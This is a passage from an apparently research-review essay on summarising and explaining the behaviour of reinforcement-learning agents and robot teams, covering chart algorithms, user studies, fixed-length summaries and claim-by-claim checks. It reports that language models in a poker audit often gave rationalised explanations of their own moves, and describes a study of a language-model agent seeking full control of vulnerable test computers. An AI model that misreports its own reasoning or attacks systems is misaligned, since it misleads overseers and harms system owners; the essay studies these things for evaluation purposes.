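| 1 | fire, obstacle, victim |
| 2 | fire, victim |
| 3 | obstacle, stairs |

The algorithm goes through the logs one at a time:

1. Draw a starting point. For robot 1, add the fire, the obstacle and the victim, joined by arrows in that order, and write "1" beside each.
2. Robot 2's tasks are already on the chart, so write "2" beside the fire and the victim. They are neighbours in its log, so draw an arrow from the fire to the victim.
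3. For robot 3, write "3" beside the obstacle and draw an arrow to it from the starting point, because it is this robot's first task. Then add the stairs, with an arrow from the obstacle.
4. Delete every arrow that a longer route makes redundant. The arrow from fire to victim goes, because the route through the obstacle already implies that order. So does the arrow from the starting point to the obstacle.

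The remaining chart runs from fire (1, 2) to obstacle (1, 3), then branches to victim (1, 2) and stairs (3). Robot 3 did not work on the fire, but the chart still shows that the fire was out before robot 3 checked the stairs, because robots 1 and 3 removed the obstacle together between those two tasks. The chart does not order the victim and the stairs, because no shared task fixes which came first.

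The links depend on the assumption that robots sharing a task finish it at the same moment. The algorithm also requires each task to occur only once. A log such as "deliver, recharge, deliver" would produce arrows that form a cycle unless someone numbered the deliveries.

### What the proof establishes

Take any route ρ through the chart. Let ρⁱ be the tasks on it that robot i took part in, and let Lⁱ be robot i's log. Boggess and colleagues define the two properties as follows:

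$$\text{correct: }\ \rho^i\sqsubseteq L^i\ \text{ for every route }\rho\text{ and every robot }i$$

$$\text{complete: for every robot }i\text{ there is a route }\rho\text{ with }\rho^i=L^i$$

The symbol ⊑ means that the tasks come in the same order as in the log, though some may be missing. An empty list also counts. For example, the route "fire, obstacle, stairs" gives "fire, obstacle" for robot 1, which matches the start of its log. The route "fire, obstacle, victim" gives "fire, victim" for robot 2, which is its whole log.

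The proof of correctness is by contradiction and starts from the assumption that some route puts two of a robot's tasks in the wrong order. Every arrow comes from a log in which the first task preceded the second, so the whole route runs forward in time. The robot's own log therefore can't have the two tasks in the opposite order.

Completeness holds because the algorithm draws an arrow between each pair of consecutive tasks in each log, so every log starts as a route, and the last step deletes an arrow only if a detour remains. The detour cannot pass through another of the robot's own tasks, because that task would have happened between the two consecutive ones and the log would list it there.

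Both properties concern one robot at a time, so three unconnected lines, each copying one robot's log, would also be correct and complete. But they would leave out all cooperation and every ordering between robots, as the separate summaries do in the two-door example.

The algorithm guarantees more than its theorem states. Assuming shared tasks end simultaneously, its chart has a path from one task to another exactly when the logs together imply that order. If no path connects two tasks, either order is consistent with every log. A theorem that stated this would be more useful to an operator.

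### One run at a time

The theorem covers a single run, or episode. Boggess and colleagues suggest simulating many episodes and showing a representative chart, such as the most frequent one. But in the largest search-and-rescue setting, with nine robots and seven tasks, 100 episodes produced 100 different charts, so none was more frequent than the others. A standard estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new is the share of past observations that occurred exactly once, which here is 100 percent. The operator would have a chart proven correct for a finished mission, but little reason to expect the next mission to match it.

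The paper notes that the number of arrows took only six different values across the 100 charts, and treats this as a sign of regularity. It is a weak sign, because swapping two robots or reversing two tasks can leave the number of arrows unchanged.

The paper's size comparison has a similar problem, because each of the paper's charts covers one episode, while the baseline covers all 100. The charts in this setting average 8 points and about 8 arrows. The baseline, which draws a separate graph for each robot, has 534 points and 525 arrows. All 100 charts together would have 800 points.

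Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, similarly criticize summaries that group an agent's situations into clusters, because these methods often draw on limited sets of runs and usually have no formal way to measure how well the summary fits the agent's decisions or unfamiliar situations. For the robot teams, one useful check would be to derive the ordering rules from one set of episodes and count how often they are broken in a new set.

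### How an answer gets its "must" and its "may"

The program does use many episodes to answer questions. Suppose the user asks, "When do robots 1 and 2 rescue the victim?" and there are two charts, the one above and one from a second run. In the second run, robots 1 and 2 put out the fire and rescue the victim, robot 3 checks the stairs alone, and nobody removes the obstacle. In both runs, the order of rescuing the victim and checking the stairs is unknown. The program records each such unknown as "yes" to avoid missing a possible precondition, and keeps a list of these unknowns.

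| Rescue in | Fire out before | Obstacle removed before | Stairs checked before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | yes | yes | unknown, entered as yes |
| Run 2 | yes | no | unknown, entered as yes |

The full table also records which robots take part and includes the points on the charts where no rescue happens. The standard Quine–McCluskey procedure looks for the shortest Boolean formula (a combination of yes-or-no facts joined by "and", "or" and "not") that is true of the rescues and false of everything else. If two successful rows differ in only one fact, the procedure merges them and drops that fact. If combinations that never occurred are counted as failures, as in the 2023 paper, the obstacle drops out here, leaving the fire and the stairs.

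The last step fills in a sentence template, using "must" for facts whose order is known and "may" for those on the list of unknowns. The result would read roughly, "For robots 1 and 2 to rescue the victim, both must take part and the fire must be out. Additionally, the stairs may need to be checked." If the template used "must" throughout, the operator might delay a rescue until robot 3 had checked the stairs. If it left the stairs out, the operator could miss a real precondition.

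"Must" still overstates what the program has found. Based on the first run alone, the answer would also have required the obstacle to be gone, but one more run removed that condition. The remaining condition means that the robots put out the fire first in every observed run. They may have learned this order as a habit, or the fire may physically block the way. To tell which, someone would have to leave the fire burning and see whether the robots still attempt the rescue.

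To answer a "why not" question, the program compares the user's scenario with the successful cases and looks for missing conditions. If the user asks why robots 1 and 2 don't rescue the victim when only the stairs have been checked, the missing condition is the fire.

The program answers "what" questions, such as "What do the robots do after the fire?", without a formula. It lists tasks that an arrow from the fire points to as certain, and tasks with no set order relative to the fire as possible. It pools these lists over all episodes, so a task listed as certain may not follow the fire in every episode. In the example, the arrow from the fire leads to the obstacle in the first run and to the victim in the second. The program would answer that the robots remove the obstacle and rescue the victim after the fire, although no robot touched the obstacle in the second run. In a foraging setting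 with nine tasks, the program listed eight certain successors to one task and no possible ones, although the average chart had only about 11 arrows in total.

The amount of hedging in the "when" answers varied greatly between settings:

| Setting | Robots | Tasks | "Must" conditions | "May" conditions | Baseline conditions, all stated as certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 54 |
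| Foraging | 9 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 104 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 0 | 153 | 267 |
| Pressure plates | 7 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 20 |

In the warehouse, all 153 conditions are "may" conditions, which Boggess and colleagues attribute to the robots working highly asynchronously. The average chart there has 19 arrows for 19 tasks, as four robots with no tasks in common would produce, and without shared tasks nothing links one robot's log to another's. Almost nothing the robots do could contradict the "may" conditions, so they hardly help an operator predict what the robots will do. The baseline's 267 firm conditions are worse, because the logs do not support stating them as certain.

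### Why separate charts mislead

The baseline in the first 2026 user study showed one graph per robot, side by side, with each robot's most likely sequence highlighted. Even if each graph is accurate, the graphs together can misrepresent the team.

Suppose robots A and B each choose one of three first jobs and never pick the same one. Each starts with the fire in 40 percent of runs, the stairs in 30 percent and the victim in 30 percent. Both graphs would highlight the fire, and a reader would naturally but wrongly conclude that the robots usually begin by fighting it together.

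Boggess (2025), in *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a summary of doctoral work, warns more generally that combining what separate robots saw can give a partial picture or show behaviours that do not exist. For query answers, the baseline pooled the conditions found for each robot, which added details irrelevant to the task and could still leave out conditions that depended on a partner.

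### What the participants could work out

Twenty people used both kinds of summary and answered six questions with each. For the new method, they saw a table of which robots did which tasks and a list of ordering rules instead of the drawn charts. The table and rules covered the three most frequent plans in 100 episodes, and participants were also told how often each plan had occurred. On average, they answered 4.25 questions correctly with the new method and 3.1 with the separate graphs. The reported test statistic implies a 95 percent interval of about 0.6 to 1.7 questions for the improvement, which excludes zero but leaves the size of the benefit uncertain.

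Although participants learned their scores before rating the summaries, they rated the new ones significantly higher on only one of the seven scales, again completeness. Boggess and colleagues suggest that the flowchart style of the separate graphs was more familiar. If so, participants found the graphs comfortable to read even though the graphs misinformed them more often.

Three plans cannot settle some of the questions, such as whether a task must "always" come before another. An order that holds in the three most frequent plans may fail in the remaining episodes, and in the nine-robot setting above, three plans would cover only 3 of the 100.

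In the second study, 21 people used the query answers to predict what a team of four robots would do. They did significantly better with the new answers on all three types of question. The average improvement was between two and three times its standard deviation across participants, a very large effect. They also rated the new answers significantly higher on all seven scales.

However, participants could easily answer the "what" questions by copying from the explanation. In the sample screen, the explanation lists the victim and the obstacle as tasks that will come next and the fire as a task that may come next. Participants were then asked which tasks "could occur". The baseline never lists possible tasks, so its readers could not find the fire in the text. The "why not" questions were a better test, because participants read an explanation of a failure on one map and had to predict what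 would happen on another. Neither study had a no-explanation condition, so the results show an advantage over the baseline but do not measure prediction gain.

A list of 153 possible conditions would also be too long to use in the field. Boggess proposed having a language model condense such answers, and noted the risk that hallucinations would alter crucial information. The theorem applies only to the chart, so it would not guarantee that a paraphrase is correct. For example, if the model shortened "may need to be checked" to "must be checked", it would make the statement false.

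## Summaries held to a fixed length

Anyone who shortens an account of a strategy has to decide what to leave out. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, wrote this problem down for single agents, and the formula carries over to teams. A summary T consists of k examples, each a situation with the action the agent takes there. A reader who generalises from examples in some way M will reconstruct a policy π̂(T, M). The best summary is the one whose reconstruction comes closest to the real policy π:

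$$\max_{T}\ \rho\big(\hat\pi(T,M),\,\pi\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |T|=k$$

The similarity ρ can be fidelity, the share of matching actions, and k can count words or rules instead of examples. The formula needs M because k examples leave most situations uncovered, and the reader has to fill them in. Suppose a summary shows a robot turning left at a red door. One reader will expect it to turn left at every red door, while another will conclude that its goal is the charger behind this one, so the two readers need different second examples.

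### Picking the moments that matter

An earlier method, which researchers still use as a baseline, left the reader out. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, had a program play 50 games of *Ms. Pac-Man* and cut the recording down to five clips of 40 steps each. The clips surround the moments with the highest importance, defined as

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

where Q(s, a) is the agent's own estimate of the reward to come if it takes action a in situation s. A junction where every turn is equally good scores zero, and a corner with a ghost close behind scores high.

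Forty people watched clips of two agents and chose the one they would want to play for them. Their odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with the method's clips as with five random ones, and 12 times as high as with the first five clips of play. The opening clips misled people about the best agent, probably because it took more risks early on. A second version of the method avoids near-duplicates by comparing each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary. In a test with 48 more people, this version raised the odds of a correct choice about fourfold for the two agents that were hardest to tell apart, but made no significant difference for the other pairs.

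People's confidence did not track their success. In one comparison, they chose much better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident in their choices. Amir and Amir suspect that people assume a short summary is sufficient because they cannot see what it leaves out.

Readers may also learn nothing new from a high-stakes moment. If everyone would guess that Pac-Man flees from a ghost, a clip of it fleeing takes up a fifth of the summary without changing anyone's predictions. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents of very different ability may get similar summaries if they act alike in the important situations.

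### Readers who imitate and readers who infer goals

Lage and colleagues compared two kinds of reader. An imitating reader finds the most similar example and expects the same action. A goal-inferring reader works out the agent's goal, then plans as the agent would. For imitators, the researchers' program added the example that left the fewest wrong predictions in other situations. For goal-inferrers, it picked short sequences of play that ruled out the most alternative goals.

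They first used programs as readers, with summaries of 24 examples for a simulated HIV treatment and a grid of coloured squares, and 12 for a small *Pac-Man* maze. Reconstructions were generally best when the summary was meant for that type of reader. One exception was the maze, where goal-inferring programs did equally well with the summary meant for imitators. On the grid, the imitating programs' reconstructions kept improving as summaries grew to 60 examples, the longest tested. The benefit of a longer summary therefore also depends on M.

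Next, 147 people each studied one summary of the HIV treatment or the grid and predicted the agent's action in nine new situations. The HIV summaries had only 12 examples so they would fit on a page.

| Task | Summary chosen for | Imitating program | Goal-inferring program | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment, 12 examples | imitators | 89% | 44% | 45% |
| HIV treatment, 12 examples | goal-inferrers | 76% | 91% | 33% |
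| Coloured grid, 24 examples | imitators | 63% | 20% | 38% |
| Coloured grid, 24 examples | goal-inferrers | 24% | 91% | 37% |

The programs were scored on all situations outside the summary, and the people were scored on the nine questions. Guessing would score 25 percent on the HIV task and 20 percent on the grid.

On the HIV task, 78 percent of people described imitating ("I chose based on the similarity of the blood tests levels"), and only one person described inferring a goal. Participants did significantly better with the summary designed for imitators. The size of that advantage is hard to generalise, because the researchers picked nine questions on which the two summaries led to different predictions. On those questions, the imitating program scored 67 percent with the right summary and 33 percent with the wrong one, a gap of 34 points, compared with 13 points over all situations.

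The choice of summary made no difference on the grid, but the way people read it apparently did. The 20 who described inferring a goal predicted 66 percent of actions correctly, and the 11 who described imitating predicted 27 percent. People gave these descriptions after making their predictions, so some may have described a goal because they happened to find it. Others relied on things the agent ignores, and some thought it was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it responded only to colour.

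There is little later evidence on which kind of reader to expect. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, asked 25 people to explain their predictions about two simulated robots. Fifteen mostly reasoned about the robot's rewards and costs, two mostly copied earlier examples, and the rest restated the task or commented on their own confusion. Those who reasoned about rewards generally predicted best. Narayan concludes that it is reasonable to assume readers infer goals. However, the HIV results suggest the opposite, and both of Narayan's robots moved on grids with coloured markers, where goals are easy to see.

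The alternative is to find out how a particular reader thinks. The program in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) keeps a large set of guesses about what the learner believes the robot's objective is. It updates them after every example and test answer, then picks the next example to correct a likely mistake. When the number of examples is fixed, this seems the most sensible way to choose them, although the reader has to take a test along the way.

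### How many policies must share a text

A fixed-length summary can be too short to identify a policy uniquely, even for an ideal reader. Fifty words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow 10,000⁵⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ texts, most of them nonsense. An agent with five actions in each of 1,000 situations has 5¹⁰⁰⁰ possible deterministic policies, or about 10⁶⁹⁹, so each text must cover about 10⁴⁹⁹ policies on average. Two such agents have about 10¹³⁹⁸ joint policies.

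Tolerating some errors does not help much. Suppose a text is good enough if its reader predicts the right action in at least 90 percent of the 1,000 situations. About 10²⁰⁰ policies match any one reconstruction that closely, so all the texts together can adequately describe at most 10⁴⁰⁰ policies, or one in 10²⁹⁹.

This count is only weak evidence against short summaries, because nearly all of the policies counted choose an action in each situation as if at random, and training does not produce such policies. One short sentence, such as "the robot always heads for the nearest fire", can cover hundreds of situations. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) describes how neural-network policies can be turned into compact programs, which would be impossible if the policies were arbitrary. The count also doesn't show whether policies that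 share a summary differ in ways that matter to the reader.

The bound is also weak because it ignores whether a reader could understand the text. 175 words would be enough to give each of the 10⁶⁹⁹ policies its own text, but each text would be like a serial number, which no reader could understand. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, treat shortness as necessary but not sufficient for a readable explanation. They require that a fixed program be able to compute the AI's behaviour from the explanation, and they prove that the explanation's length plus a measure of the AI's errors cannot be much less than a measure of the complexity of the AI's environment. An AI that performs well in a complex environment therefore cannot have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the behaviour that matters for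 the application, which someone has to identify.

### Which two of three rules to keep

An invented example shows how much depends on that choice. Two warehouse robots share a narrow aisle, and three rules describe each of them completely:

1. If the aisle is free, it drives through (80 percent of situations).
2. If both arrive together, the robot with the heavier load goes first (15 percent).
3. If its partner enters out of turn, it reverses out and waits (5 percent).

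Assume for now that a reader predicts correctly wherever a known rule applies and wrongly everywhere else. The best one-rule summary then has a fidelity of 80 percent, the best two-rule summary 95 percent and the full set 100 percent. Fidelity rises steeply with length and then flattens, so the third rule looks like the obvious one to drop.

A wrong prediction about either of the first two rules delays the operator by one minute, while a wrong prediction about the third delays the operator by ten, because the robot reverses into the operator's trolley. Multiplying each rule's frequency by the delay from a wrong prediction, in minutes, gives weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.50.

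| Rules in the summary | Fidelity by frequency | Fidelity weighted by consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 55% |
| 2 | 15% | 10% |
| 3 | 5% | 34% |
| 1 and 2 | 95% | 66% |
| 1 and 3 | 85% | 90% |
| 2 and 3 | 20% | 45% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 100% | 100% |

The best two-rule summary now consists of the first and third rules. This pair becomes the best once a mistake about the partner's deviation counts more than three times as much as a mistake about who goes first.

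Real readers also guess correctly some of the time. If a rule applies with frequency p, a mistake about it costs c, and the reader would be right without it in a share g of cases, then including the rule is worth

$$p\,c\,(1-g)$$

A reader who doesn't know the second rule can still guess which of two robots goes first and be right half the time, so that rule is worth 0.15 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.075. The third is worth 0.5 × (1 − g), where g is the fraction of cases in which readers already guess the reversing correctly, so it is worth more than the second if g is below 0.85. To choose well, the person writing a summary needs to know what readers would assume without it, and can find out only by asking them.

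Weighting rules by consequence as well as frequency does not help a rule about off-path behaviour, because its frequency is zero and so its weight is zero, however serious the consequences. HIGHLIGHTS also misses such behaviour, because it can only select moments that occurred in its simulated games. A short summary will therefore omit a threat that the agents rarely or never carry out, unless someone decides in advance that it matters and gives it a weight by hand.

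### Fidelity curves for trained policies

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) defines the ideal version of this curve as the smallest error that any explanation of complexity k or less can achieve. This error never rises as k grows, because the simpler explanations remain available. Rao also proves Jacovi and Goldberg's point that a much simpler explanation must be wrong on some input.

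Measured curves are less tidy because they show only what one method found at each length. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) group an agent's recorded situations and describe each group in a sentence template. They then turn the sentences back into rules and test how often the rules pick the same action as the agent. They changed the length indirectly, by varying how finely the sentences divide each measurement, from two levels ("low" and "high") up to seven, which changed the number of conditions.

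For an agent that drives a car up a hill, rules with an average of 7.9 conditions matched 87.9 percent of its actions. The match rose to 91.6 percent with 15.7 conditions, then fell slightly to 90.5 percent with 21.1. Doubling the length from 7.9 conditions thus improved the match by less than four points, but it raised recall from 62.7 to 91.6 percent. Recall appears to weight each of the car's three actions equally, however rare it is. Rules that got two actions nearly always right and the third always wrong would have a recall of just under 67 percent, so the extra conditions seem mostly to cover an action the agent seldom takes.

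Terra and colleagues also varied how many rare situations the summariser could ignore. Averaged over four tasks, the rules matched 67.4 percent of actions when the summariser used the most frequent 70 percent of each group, and 63.1 percent when it used everything. The number of conditions stayed at 15.9. The researchers conclude that the rare situations are mostly outliers and that leaving them out is justified. That may be true when the task is controlling a car on a hill, but in a team the rare situation may be the one in which a partner deviates, and removing it would raise a score weighted by frequency.

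One of the four tasks involved several agents. Separate copies of one policy controlled the antenna tilt at seven mobile-phone base stations. Rules with about 17 conditions matched 70 percent of the actions, and rules with 20 conditions, graded more finely, matched 80 percent. However, the rules describe one antenna at a time, and the test did not cover how the antennas respond to each other.

### Comparing explanations of different lengths

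A longer explanation can score better in a comparison just because it contains more facts, or worse because the reader gives up halfway. A fair test therefore first requires explanations of equal length. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which concerns language models rather than agents' policies, gives each type of explanation the same number of distinct tokens before comparing how well they help a second model predict the model being explained.

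If summaries aren't held to a fixed length, a method may fail only because its output was too short. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), also about language models, found that explanations built on a single highly ranked word hardly helped a predictor and sometimes made its predictions worse. The words had scored as important but gave too little information out of context. Having a language model rewrite explanations more fluently did not reliably help, so the problem seems to have been the lack of information.

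Holding two explanations to the same length also requires a unit that means the same for both. Terra and colleagues count conditions, but one of their sample conditions for the antennas combines five measurements, so 20 conditions could contain 100 separate facts. Twelve examples of HIV treatment show six blood values each. For human readers, word count or reading time would be a fairer measure than the number of rules.

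Testing summaries at one length is not enough, because their ranking may change with the budget. *MaxIM* (2026), a study of programs that summarise documents, tests budgets of 100, 300, 500 and 800 tokens. Its own method scored 34.3 percent on a multiple-choice test with 100 tokens, more than the 31.3 percent that a model given a simple prompt scored with 500. The method reached 66.4 percent with 500 tokens and levelled off at 67.0, so the last few hundred tokens added almost nothing, which a single score would not show. Nobody seems to have published scores across a range of budgets for plain-language summaries of a team's strategy.

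If the curve is low, either the method is poor or no short summary would do better. For rules and small trees, it may be possible to tell which. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that exact solvers can search for the tree or rule list that best reproduces the original model's outputs under a size limit. The result would show the best score possible at each length for the situations tested. *ORCAID* (2026) instead lets its surrogates of single-agent policies grow until their error on fresh data stops falling. This shows how long a method's summary of a given policy can get before extra length stops helping, which may be far longer than anyone will read.

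### Checking what was cut

Two summaries of equal length and equal fidelity can omit different things, so comparing them also requires a list of what each leaves out. Veronese and colleagues, who look for the shortest set of logical rules that fits an agent's recorded choices, calculate an activation rate for each action, which is the share of the agent's uses of that action that the rules also imply. A low rate for braking, for example, means that the rules miss most of the braking, even if overall fidelity is high. False alarms do not lower the rate, so a rule that always predicted braking would get a perfect rate for braking. Testers therefore also have to count how often the rules predict an action that the agent does not take.

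A short account of a model can omit much of it without containing anything false, for example by keeping only the paths to one outcome. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) studied a single language-model agent that tries to gain full control of deliberately vulnerable computers. They learned a diagram from 20 recorded runs on each computer, showing the kinds of command the agent uses, the kinds of response it gets and the probability of each next step. The diagram for one computer had 57 states. Keeping only the shortest paths to success reduced it to seven, which show that the agent starts by exploring and that the crucial step is reading the history of earlier commands.

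The seven states show how the agent succeeds. They leave out failed attempts, loops and detours, so they are not enough to predict its next command or notice that it is stuck. On another computer, the learned model showed behavior that a diagram of only the shortest paths would omit: after finding a permission it could exploit immediately, the agent did so in only 30 percent of cases and otherwise kept exploring.

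A second pruning method, which merges states the agent loops between, reduced another diagram from 41 states to seven. It also merged a step that was important to success, reading a particular file, into a block made up mainly of exploration. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues point this out themselves, and have not yet tested whether people understand the shortened diagrams.

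## Checking a written explanation claim by claim

Readers can't tell from a single score for a whole summary which sentences are false, and the rescue study suggests that they won't reliably find the false ones themselves. Several research groups therefore split an explanation into claims and check each one. They check the claims against different things, so a good score doesn't mean the same thing in each case.

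In an invented example, a poker program must put in 50 chips to stay in a hand. The pot holds 100 chips, including an opponent's bet. The program folds, and someone explains, "It folded because its hand was weak." In fact, the program folds whenever it must put in 50 chips or more, whatever cards it holds. The explanation is false, but only one of the three checks below would catch the error.

### Splitting the text

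Splitting turns a text into statements that can each be true or false on their own. For example, "The robots put out the fire first and never enter a room alone" becomes two claims. A checker that treats such a sentence as one claim may accept all of it because half of it is right. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this as a recurring error in automatic fact-checking.

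Language models seem to split ordinary factual text into separate claims well. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 texts. One claim misstated the original, and 13 others made no sense without the surrounding text.

Explanations of teams are riskier to split because the important part may be the link between two statements. "B waits because A goes first" splits into "B waits" and "A goes first", which can both be true even if B would have waited anyway. *The Warrant Gap* (2026), another fact-checking study, tries rechecking each part with the full claim as context. For a team, it seems safer to write the link as a separate claim, such as "If A did not go first, B would not wait."

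The score also depends on how finely the checker splits the summary into claims. A summary with one true sentence and one false one scores 50 percent if each sentence counts as one claim, but 80 percent if the true sentence is split into four. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that earlier studies found such effects, and that splitting did not consistently improve fact-checking. The scores of two summaries are comparable only if both were split by the same rule.

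### Agreement with experts

*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) used a language model to summarise the behaviour of agents that acted alone in small grids, for example to find a key and unlock a door. A program converted 50 recorded episodes per agent into text, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote ten summaries from them. The researchers represented the meaning of each summary as a list of numbers, averaged the ten lists, and kept the summary fifth closest to the average. They reasoned that summaries near the average tend to be too general and those far from it too specific.

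Six graduate students with experience of training such agents served as experts, three for each agent. They watched about two minutes of video per agent and wrote their own summaries, following nearly the same instructions as the language model so that the comparison would be fair. Both kinds of summary were then broken down into key points, and each expert also judged the model's points that they had not mentioned themselves. The two scores for one expert are

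$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{model's points accepted}+\tfrac12\,\text{partly accepted}}{\text{all the model's points}}$$

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{expert's points covered}+\tfrac12\,\text{partly covered}}{\text{all the expert's points}}$$

Suppose the model makes ten points, and an expert accepts seven, partly accepts two and rejects one. Precision is then 8/10, or 0.80. If the expert wrote six points and the model's summary covers four fully and one partly, recall is 4.5/6, or 0.75. A model could raise its recall by listing everything an agent might do, but this would lower its precision.

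Averaged over experts and six agents, precision was 0.819 and recall 0.814. Precision ranged from 0.769 for an agent that dodges moving obstacles to 0.864 for one of the key-and-door agents. The 2026 version, *From Actions to Words*, adds two agents in Crafter, a survival game similar to *Minecraft*, which raises mean precision to 0.839. The formula in that version uses the most favourable expert's verdict on each point, but the results table averages over the experts. Applying the formula would give scores at least as high as those in the table.

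A precision of 0.82 could mean that experts accepted 82 percent of the points and rejected the rest, or that they accepted 64 percent, partly accepted 36 percent and rejected none, since a partly accepted point counts as half. It therefore does not show that 18 percent of the points were invented. Experts also disagreed about the same text. Two gave the summary of the obstacle-dodging agent 0.692, and the third gave it 0.923.

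All three experts rejected the claim that an agent crossing a walled grid "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". The 2025 paper calls this claim a possible hallucination, and the 2026 version drops the word "possible". The earlier wording fits the evidence better, because although the experts saw no such habit, a video cannot show whether the agent's choices depend on nearby walls. To find out, someone would have to add or remove a wall and see whether those choices change.

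Experts can also miss false statements for the same reason. The sample summary in the 2025 paper contains two errors that nobody could discover from two minutes of video. It refers to 70 episodes, although the model received 50. It also states that the agent has to move closer to distant objects to detect them, although the paper describes this agent as seeing every square in front of it.

Experts would also accept the explanation of the poker program, because they would see it fold weak cards, and the claim would get the top score for precision. Their agreement is useful evidence that the description matches what observers see, but they would not discover the program's rule about the price of calling until they saw it fold a strong hand.

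The user study has the same limit. Of the 192 participants, 75.5 percent preferred the written summary to the HIGHLIGHTS videos. One liked that it explained why the agent sometimes seemed to turn at random corners, but the participants could not check that reason. Readers of the text were significantly more confident when identifying one of the three agents, though not significantly more accurate.

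### Agreement with the odds

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TriEx*, audited the reasons that language models gave for their own decisions in multiplayer no-limit Texas Hold'em. Six models played against one another and against five programs with fixed styles. Before each action, a model stated whether its hand was weak, medium or strong, its intended level of risk, its goal, and how its beliefs about an opponent influenced it. The researchers asked for the reasons first so that the models would not justify a move they had already made. They used fixed categories so that they could compare each statement with the game.

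The comparison is between pot odds and equity. Pot odds are the price of staying in divided by the size of the pot once that price is paid. For the invented program, they are 50/150, or one third. Equity is the estimated chance of winning, which Wang and colleagues calculated by dealing the unknown cards at random many times. Ignoring later betting, a player should stay in if equity exceeds the pot odds. If the program's equity is 20 percent, staying in wins 100 chips one time in five and loses 50 the other four times, for an average loss of 20 chips.

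The claim "It folded because its hand was weak" also passes this check, because the hand was weak, folding was correct, and the reason fits the action. The audit covers only the hand that was dealt, so it doesn't reveal that the program would have folded a pair of aces too.

A rule-based check and a language model judge assessed each decision. The judge scored the explanation's faithfulness from 1 to 5 and indicated whether the explanation was probably a rationalisation, meaning a reason made up to fit the move.

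| Betting round | Decisions | Judge's mean score | Rationalised, according to judge | Rationalised, according to rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preflop (no shared cards) | 1,533 | 3.92 | 31% | 15% |
| Flop (three shared cards) | 411 | 3.03 | 61% | 27% |
| Turn (four) | 291 | 2.88 | 64% | 33% |
| River (five) | 192 | 2.86 | 65% | 39% |

The judged rate of rationalisation almost doubled once shared cards were dealt, then hardly changed. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models' explanations become less faithful as decisions become more complex.

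The figures support a narrower conclusion, that the stated reasons fit the cards, the odds and the action less well in later rounds. The judge's instructions require a low mark for hand strength whenever the stated strength differs from the computed one. A model that misjudges its hand, acts on that belief and reports it honestly therefore loses marks for faithfulness, and such misjudgements may well be more common once shared cards make hands harder to assess. According to the paper, the models received the equity estimate, but the printed prompt has no place for it. If they didn't receive it, honest misjudgements would be even more likely.

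A separate problem is that the rules counted all 278 high-risk actions as rationalised. These actions rose from 9 percent of decisions in the first round to 17 percent in the final round, which accounts for about a third of the increase in the last column.

A faithful explanation can also fail this audit. Suppose a player stays in because both its cards are red, and says so. If it would have folded with black cards, the explanation is faithful, but the reasoning is bad. Agreement with the odds shows that the reasoning is sound, and Wang and colleagues describe their rules as a reference point, not as the truth about whether an explanation is correct.

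### Tests on the agent

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, treat each claim as a hypothesis and test it on the agent. They trained three agents to play Crafter alone. One had extra rewards for progress towards diamonds, one for filling its inventory, and one lost reward for attacking monsters. A language model then answered questions such as "Why does the model craft a pickaxe instead of a sword?" in these steps:

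1. The language model chooses analysis tools, reads their results and drafts an answer.
2. It lists the claims in the draft and marks those that rest only on estimates or on its own general knowledge.
3. For each marked claim, it plans up to three tests in which the claim predicts what the agent will do.
4. A program edits the state of the game, runs the agent on the edited state and returns the action. A second tool can search for a change that alters the agent's decision.
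5. The language model keeps the claims that pass, removes or rewrites those that fail, and omits or hedges those that remain unclear.

In the paper's example, one claim in the draft is that the agent makes a stone pickaxe because it prioritises gathering iron. The program can remove everything related to iron from the state. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, the claim fails. Kim and colleagues take this logic from the philosopher Karl Popper's view that a test counts in a claim's favour only if the claim could have failed it. At this stage they allow only tools that run the agent itself, because tools that estimate which inputs matter can be wrong.

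This check shows that the poker program's stated reason for folding, its weak cards, is wrong. The tester replaces the weak cards with a pair of aces and changes nothing else, and the program still folds. If the tester then restores the weak cards and lowers the amount needed to call to 10 chips, the program stays in, which suggests that it folded because of the size of the bet.

Kim and colleagues scored the final answers in a similar way. An evaluating language model read each answer and wrote five predictions, each consisting of an edit to the game and the action that the agent should then take. The program made the edits, and the agent's actual choice decided whether the prediction was right. The results cover 41 questions:

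| Method | Correct predictions | Fluency (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of the analysis tools | 20% | 0.26 |
| Language model with no tools | 14% | 0.99 |
| Tools and a draft, no verification | 17% | 0.99 |
| Draft revised after general reflection | 18% | 0.96 |
| Draft revised after tests on the agent | 46% | 0.97 |

Asking the language model to reconsider its draft barely helped. On identical drafts, the tested version did better than the reconsidered one on 34 of the 41 questions. Fluent answers were no more likely to be right than less fluent ones.

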